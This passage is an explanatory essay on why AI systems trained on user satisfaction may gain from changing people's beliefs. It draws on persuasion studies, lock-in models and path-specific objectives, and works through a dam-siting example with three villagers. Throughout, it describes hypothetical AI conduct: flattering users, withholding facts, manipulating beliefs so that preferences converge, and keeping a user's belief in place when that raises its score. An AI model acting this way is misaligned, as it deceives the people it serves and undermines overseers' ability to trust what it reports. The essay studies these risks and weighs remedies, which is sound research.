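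Carroll and colleagues see a related risk in reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way to train chatbots. People compare a model's answers, and training favours the ones they prefer. Because people judge an answer after reading it, this resembles using the scores they end up with, and it can reward flattery or hiding information. Chatbots sometimes flatter users, which fits this account but doesn't show that they plan to change anyone's values.

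### What AI can do to people's beliefs

There is now good evidence that AI systems can change people's beliefs. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), 2,190 people who believed a conspiracy theory discussed it with the language model GPT-4 Turbo, which replied to the evidence each person gave. Their belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. Their belief in unrelated conspiracy theories fell too. If beliefs are connected in this way, an AI that argued Ana out of believing in the spirit might also unintentionally weaken some of her other beliefs.

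Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION* reports that a professional fact-checker rated 99.2% of the model's claims true and none false. But Science News' *Talking to a chatbot may weaken someone's belief in conspiracy theories* notes that most participants still believed the theory afterwards.

Models can also spread false beliefs. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, asked Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then told a model to argue for it or against it. The model, a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards, raised belief by 13.6 points on a 100-point scale when it argued for the theory and lowered it by 12.1 when it argued against it. The standard version had similar effects in both directions. Participants trusted AI more after a conversation that misled them than after one that corrected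 them. But arguments against a theory more often produced very large changes, and when a second conversation corrected the false claims, belief fell below where it had started.

The best comparison of AI with human persuaders is *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first, people rated their agreement with a British policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the topics and prepared for about eight hours. They moved opinions 8.3 points more than an unrelated chat did, and AI beat them by 4.6 points. In a later experiment, AI raised donations to a charity by more than three times as much as professional fundraisers did.

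The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information its messages contain. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and message length, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted the conversation's effect better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants mostly could not tell which claims were false.

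Among people the researchers contacted again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. A lasting change in Ana's views would therefore probably take repeated conversations. If the AI persuaded her, built at the pool and then let her old belief return, the total would drop to 200, below the 240 from building the dam upstream.

These experiments were about conspiracy theories, policies and donations, not religion. Ana's belief may rest on her grandmother's stories and the elders' dreams, and a long list of checkable claims might not change it. The researchers also told the models to persuade people. The results show that AI systems can change people's beliefs, but not that any system does this without being told to, or does it to make people's values easier to combine.

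### Whether AI makes people's views more alike

People's beliefs could also converge without any attempt at persuasion. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, model an AI that learns what its users believe, combines it and reports the result back to them. Each user treats the report as independent evidence, although it already contains that user's own opinion. The AI then learns the users' strengthened beliefs and the cycle repeats. Let n be the number of users, λ₁ the weight the AI gives each user's belief, and λ₂ the weight each user gives the AI's, where 1 means as much weight as one's own. Qiu and colleagues prove that if

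n × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1

the users will never settle on the truth, however much evidence they each collect. With 100 users, it is enough for both weights to be just above 0.1. The proof assumes that users don't talk to each other and that the AI has no other source of information. Qiu and colleagues accept that fact-checking and an AI's independent knowledge would pull the other way.

They also ran a simulation in which 100 characters, each played by a language model, repeatedly consulted an authority that only summarised their own views. On one question, the characters began in two camps and held nearly the same opinion after 200 rounds. Their evidence about real people comes from a collection of conversations with OpenAI's GPT models. The range of ideas in users' messages sometimes dropped suddenly after OpenAI released a new version and stayed lower, but in some cases it rose. This is weak evidence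 about beliefs, because people may have started using the new version for different tasks.

Another simulation, *GenAI as an 'Invisible Hand' in Opinion Dynamics* (2026), found that a language model told to be neutral pulled groups with strong shared views towards the middle. A model that tailored its messages to each user had the largest effect. If real people respond the same way, even a neutral assistant could slowly weaken the beliefs of a village that mostly agreed with Ana.

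A company that measured only satisfaction would count this kind of accidental convergence as success, because the valley's total would rise from 240 towards 300. Models of one person and one AI can miss this convergence, so *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) studies whole populations, and how the result depends on who influences whom and how much people differ.

### Ways to weaken the incentive

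The simplest remedy is to keep using the scores people start with. The AI then wouldn't gain from either campaign, but anyone who later changed their mind would be worse off. If Ana stopped believing for her own reasons, the AI would go on protecting a spirit that nobody believed in. It could even have a reason to stop her from changing her mind. Suppose that any dam needs everyone's consent. If Ana lost her belief, all three would choose the pool, which is worth only 200 on the starting scores, so the AI would do better if she kept believing. Carroll and colleagues call this lock-in. They add that asking people again from time to time may not help, because someone whose beliefs the AI has already shaped may ask it to continue.

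In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) try to remove an AI's incentive to change people's beliefs without requiring those beliefs to stay fixed. They call part of the world delicate if it is easy to manipulate and hard to say what it should be like, and they suggest political beliefs as an example. The AI scores each plan as if the delicate part had developed as it would have by default.

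In one illustration, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts, but a person is blocking the short path beside a river. Pushing the person into the river would earn 10 points, and going the long way would earn 1. If the agent scores every plan as if the person were still on the path, pushing gains nothing, so the agent goes the long way. But if the person falls in for some other reason, the agent takes the short path. An AI built this way would have no reason to persuade Ana, but it could still respond if she changed her mind by herself.

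The method removes the AI's reason to change beliefs, but beliefs can still change as a side effect. When Farquhar and colleagues tried it in a version of the news simulation, users' interests still drifted, though less. Even random recommendations caused some drift. The method is therefore safe only if accidental influence does little harm. The fading effects that Hackenburg and colleagues found are reassuring about single conversations, but they are much weaker evidence about an assistant that people consult every day.

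*Constructive Alignment* (2026) includes how people's judgments change during long use of an AI among the things designers have to get right, and says the field still lacks an account of how those judgments should change. Without one, designers could cap how far an AI may change anyone's beliefs. A cap would stop a year-long persuasion campaign, but it would also limit honest explanations. It would also require an estimate of what people would believe without the AI, which gets harder to make once the whole valley uses it.

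Consent would let Ana decide for herself. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) defines influence as manipulation when a system pursues a hidden aim that the user hasn't agreed to, and as persuasion when it argues openly for a position. By this standard, the AI could avoid manipulating Ana by telling her that it wanted to change her mind so that the three would agree, and letting her refuse. She would have to consent beforehand, since she would probably approve of the change once it had happened. Disclosure may not protect her much if she accepts. Hackenburg and colleagues report that labelling messages as AI-generated has not made them less persuasive.

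Experimental evidence directly supports a rule that the AI must tell the truth. When Costello, Pelrine and colleagues told the standard GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments, its arguments for conspiracy theories raised belief in them by 4.6 points instead of 11.9. Its arguments against them lowered belief by 11.0 points, about as much as before. The rule therefore favours true beliefs, but it did not eliminate the misleading effect. About 6% of the claims for the conspiracy theories were still false, and a model can also mislead by choosing which true things to mention.

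In the river example, truthfulness affects only which way the AI tries to change people's beliefs. If there is no spirit, an honest AI can't persuade Ben and Chloe that there is one, but it still gains 60 points by persuading Ana that there isn't. It would also be relying on its own view of whether the spirit exists, which was the problem with the plan to correct everyone's beliefs.

### Honest information changes beliefs too

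Suppose Ana asks the AI why elders in two villages have bad dreams on the same nights. The AI has compared the dates with recordings of the river and found that the dreams follow the loudest nights. If it tells her, she may start to doubt the spirit, and the total may rise. A rule against ever changing her beliefs would force the AI to withhold a fact she asked for, and would also stop it from warning her about a flood. If the AI stays silent, Ana may go on believing in the spirit only because nobody told her what the recordings show.

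Krueger and colleagues therefore distinguish an AI that has no incentive to change people's preferences from one that has an incentive to preserve them. They prefer the first, because they don't want to prevent changes that come from good arguments or evidence. Under this approach, the AI answers Ana because she asked, regardless of how the answer affects her scores.

People overseeing the AI could check this by comparing how readily it mentions facts that would make agreement harder and facts that would make it easier. Suppose all three people believe there is no spirit, so the dam at the pool scores 300, and the AI then finds good evidence that there is one. If the evidence would convince only Ana, telling her would cut the best total to 240. An AI that maximised the total would not tell her, but one that ignored its effect on the total would.

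Even an AI that passed this check would influence people, because it has to decide what to mention and in what order. Even if every statement is true, Ana may go on opposing a dam at the pool or end up agreeing with Ben, depending on whether she hears about the river's ecology or the recordings first. She can limit this influence by choosing her own questions and putting them to the elders as well.
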